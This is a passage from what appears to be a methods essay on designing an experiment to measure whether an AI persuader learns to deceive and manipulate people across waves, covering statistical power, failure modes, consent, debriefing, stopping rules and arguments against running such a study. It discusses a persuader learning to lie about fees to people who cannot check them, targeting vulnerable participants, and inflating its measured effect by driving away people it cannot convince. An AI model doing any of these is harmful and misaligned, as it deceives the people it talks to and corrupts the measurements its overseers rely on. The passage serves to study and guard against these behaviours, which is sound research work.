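The fact sheet makes false claims easy to count, much as the fixed list of evidence did in Wei and colleagues' courtroom study. Identifying pressure takes more judgement. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for manipulative tactics, they checked its labels against 5,401 annotations by crowd workers, as well as some by experts. The labelling model should stay the same throughout the study and shouldn't know which arm or wave a message came from. It also needs to label the real conversations,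 because Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in simulated ones.

Changes in the rate of deception are fairly hard to detect. If 9% of conversations initially contain a false claim, a study with 300 people per arm in each of six waves could reliably detect a rise to about 17%, but could miss a rise to 13%.

An average can also hide targeting of a vulnerable group. Suppose a tenth of participants find the fact sheet hard to follow, and the persuader's effect on them grows by 20 points while its effect on everyone else stays the same. The overall average rises by only 2 points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect as a trend. Analysing that tenth separately would reveal the change, because 30 people per arm in each wave are enough to detect about 13 points. But if the vulnerable group were only 2% of participants, as in one of the experiments by Williams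 and colleagues, there would be six of them per arm in each wave, and the study would probably miss all but a very large effect.

Recruiting more vulnerable people would solve the statistical problem but raise an ethical one. A gentler approach is to create a mild weakness at random, for instance by giving one person in five a fact sheet that omits the fees. The researchers could then see whether the persuader learns to lie about fees mainly to people who say they can't check them.

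### Six waves of 300 people

With six waves, three arms and 300 people per arm in each wave, the study needs 5,400 people. Moore and colleagues paid $2.50 per conversation, and at that rate the study would cost $13,500 before fees. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is 15 points after adjusting for their starting views, the standard error of the average rating in one arm and wave is $15/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.87 points.

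To measure learning, the researchers fit a straight line through each arm's six averages and compare the slopes. The smallest difference in slope that they would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, is

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{nS}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of people per arm and wave. $S$ measures how spread out the waves are. For six waves it is the sum of the squared distances of the numbers 1 to 6 from their midpoint, which is 17.5. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the usual constants for significance and power.

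| People per arm and wave | People in all | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference per wave (points) | Detectable difference from first wave to last (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,700 | 1.22 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 5,400 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 600 | 10,800 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,200 | 21,600 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Halving the sample to 150 raises the smallest detectable gain from about 4 points to nearly 6. Precision falls by the same amount if researchers analyze only the half of participants whom the persuader steered towards the worse account, which is arguably the more important half. They should choose the sample size with that analysis in mind.

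Four points would be a large gain for a persuader that has received only 1,500 results by its last wave. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues added only 2.3 points after training on 56,283 conversations. A study with 300 people per arm and wave could easily find no significant slope even if the persuader was learning, so its researchers should report the range of slopes that remain plausible.

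A straight line also describes fast learners badly. If a persuader gained 4 points from its first batch of results and then stopped improving, the fitted slope would be only about 0.6 points per wave. The researchers should therefore also plan to compare the arms' average effects over waves two to six, which can detect a difference of about 1.5 points. The persuaders are identical in the first wave, so a large difference between the arms in that wave would suggest a fault in the assignment.

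The design doesn't need a group that hears no persuasion, because the fixed persuader is the baseline. A small control group would still help show how large the overall effects are. Moore and colleagues had their control group rate one claim but discuss another, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

### More than one learner

These calculations account for differences between people but not for chance in how the persuader learns. Two copies of the same persuader could write different lessons after the first wave and then drift further apart. In one of the experiments by Mao and colleagues, 16 training runs with random rewards improved a model's accuracy by 4.5 points on average, but the best run raised it from 13.5% to 80%.

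*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about retraining language models, applies the usual formula for statistical power to whole training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 100. Most published gains of that size are based on far fewer runs.

Suppose the true slopes vary between persuaders with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per wave, in both the learning and shuffled arms. With one persuader per arm, the detectable difference between the arms is then about 2.1 points per wave instead of 0.8. With six independent persuaders per arm, each talking to 50 people per wave, it falls to about 1.2, but each persuader has a sixth as many results to learn from and will probably learn more slowly. Giving each persuader 300 people per wave would avoid this, but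 it would require 23,400 participants and cost about $58,500.

### Failures and their signs

*Drift in recruitment.* People who sign up early may differ from those who sign up late. This usually shows up as a trend in the fixed arm or in participants' starting views. Comparing slopes removes drift that adds the same number of points in every arm, but not drift that multiplies the effects. If people in the last wave are 20% easier to persuade, a persuader with an effect of 10 points gains 2 points, while one with an effect of 5 gains 1. Recruiting at the same hours and weekdays in every wave reduces the risk.

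A company may update a model during the study without changing its name. A sudden jump in all three arms would be one sign of this. Researchers can avoid the problem by running their own copy of an open model, or at least detect it by sending the same test prompts before every wave. Changing a model's settings can also change the results. Verma describes a model that led its untrained version by 16.7 points but trailed it by 23.6 once the researchers switched on extended reasoning for the comparison.

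If ratings bunch near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect flattens the learning curve even if the persuader is still improving. In the first quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. Because the first figure has little room to rise, a system that improved equally at honest and deceptive persuasion would appear to be learning mainly to deceive. The savings accounts should therefore be similar enough that many people start out undecided.

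Participants who guess the study's purpose may resist because they suspect manipulation, or go along with it to be helpful. Asking all participants at the end what they thought the study was about will show whether suspicion differs between arms. Removing suspicious participants from the analysis would be a mistake, because they may be the ones a clumsy persuader failed to influence.

If a task has a checkable answer, participants may ask a chatbot for it, which would teach the persuader to influence another AI. How often this happens depends on where the participants come from. Sehgal and colleagues compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found AI help in 1% of submissions, with 5% of workers responsible for 64% of the cases. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.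 Telling people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

Fully automated participants seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies, but 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers can't test.

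A persuader could raise its measured average effect by driving away the people it can't convince. If 15% of participants don't change their minds and then quit, a true average effect of 8 points would be measured as 9.4. In the debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5% to 5% of targets left before giving a final answer, and the rate differed between arms in two of the four experiments. The researchers checked that their main result held under the worst plausible assumptions about the people who left.

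If researchers test for a difference in slope after every wave from the second onwards and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to roughly 18%. A study that ended early without explanation may have done this. To avoid the problem, researchers should register the number of waves and the analysis in advance, or use stricter thresholds designed for repeated testing.

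### Whether the study creates what it warns about

A successful study produces a system that is better at manipulating people than the one it started with, along with a record of how it improved. It also misleads some of its participants. The researchers have to deal with both problems, but the usual rules for research on people mainly cover the second.

Participants can consent to limited deception. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed incentives, told participants that they would talk to an AI and that the researchers would not describe everything in advance. Such warnings probably make people more careful, which would lower the measured effects, but they do so in every arm of the study.

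The consent form for a study of learning also needs to say that the participant's responses will help train a system to persuade other people, because someone who would happily argue with a chatbot for twenty minutes might refuse to help train one.

Debriefing should follow immediately and correct every false claim. The conspiracy study made this mandatory for everyone it had exposed to potentially false claims, and Akbulut and colleagues added a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a debriefing in which the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden strategies step by step, and participants could withdraw their data or keep a copy. Data is harder to withdraw once a system has learned from it. Updating the persuader only between waves gives participants time to withdraw first.

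Someone outside the research team also has to be able to decide to stop the study. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, a system immediately alerted staff to sensitive or unsafe conversations so that they could respond. A persuader that learns needs stricter limits, because its behaviour in the fifth wave may be very different from what the researchers approved before the first. Stopping at the first lie would make it impossible to measure how deception grows, so the rules might allow false claims about the invented accounts but require stopping the study if the persuader threatens people or uses their real debts or illnesses against them. If the study stops early, the researchers should still report the data and the reason for stopping.

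The amount of ethics review such studies receive varies. Three bodies, including one at the UK AI Security Institute, approved the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Boards at Yale and Columbia judged the experiment by Velez and colleagues exempt from full review. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* had no review, on the grounds that it used only questionnaires and involved no intervention. That reasoning is hard to accept, because the study trained a model to be more persuasive and then measured how much its texts changed people's attitudes.

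Even a careful ethics board might not consider what happens to the trained system, because under American federal rules boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A separate security review should therefore decide who can use the system, where the researchers store it and when they delete it. Researchers could sensibly follow Hackenburg and colleagues, who withheld most transcripts from their debater study but published the measurements they had computed from them. The file of lessons needs the same protection as the transcripts, so papers should not quote its best lines.

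The invented products offer some protection because few criminals would want to sell them. The protection may be small, though, because a habit of making false claims can carry over to other subjects, as it did with the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study.

### The case for not running it

Opponents could say that no set of safeguards justifies building a better manipulator on purpose. Files can leak, and readers learn from even a cautious paper that the method works. The safeguards also weaken the evidence. A persuader that talks to warned volunteers about a fictional saver may learn slowly, and a company or regulator could cite the flat learning curve as proof that there is little to worry about.

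The usual reply is that companies such as Chai Research and Meta have already trained systems on people's reactions on a much larger scale, so a persuader with 1,500 results adds little to what they can do. The covert Reddit experiment also showed that some researchers will test persuasion on people who never agreed to it, so refusing to run careful studies doesn't prevent such experiments.

That reply applies better to large companies than to small operators, who may gain more from a tested recipe. It also doesn't show that researchers need to build a new persuader. A company that already trains on its users' reactions could save successive versions of its system and let independent researchers test them on consenting volunteers. This would measure learning in an existing system, and researchers should try it first. But it requires the company's cooperation, and it can't include a shuffled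 arm unless the company trains another version.

Without a study, developers and regulators can only guess how quickly AI systems learn to manipulate people. A small study therefore seems defensible if it uses invented products, stores what the system learns in a file that can be deleted, and tightly controls the data. Retraining a leading model on thousands of people's political views would be much harder to justify, because anyone who stole the model's weights could use them immediately.
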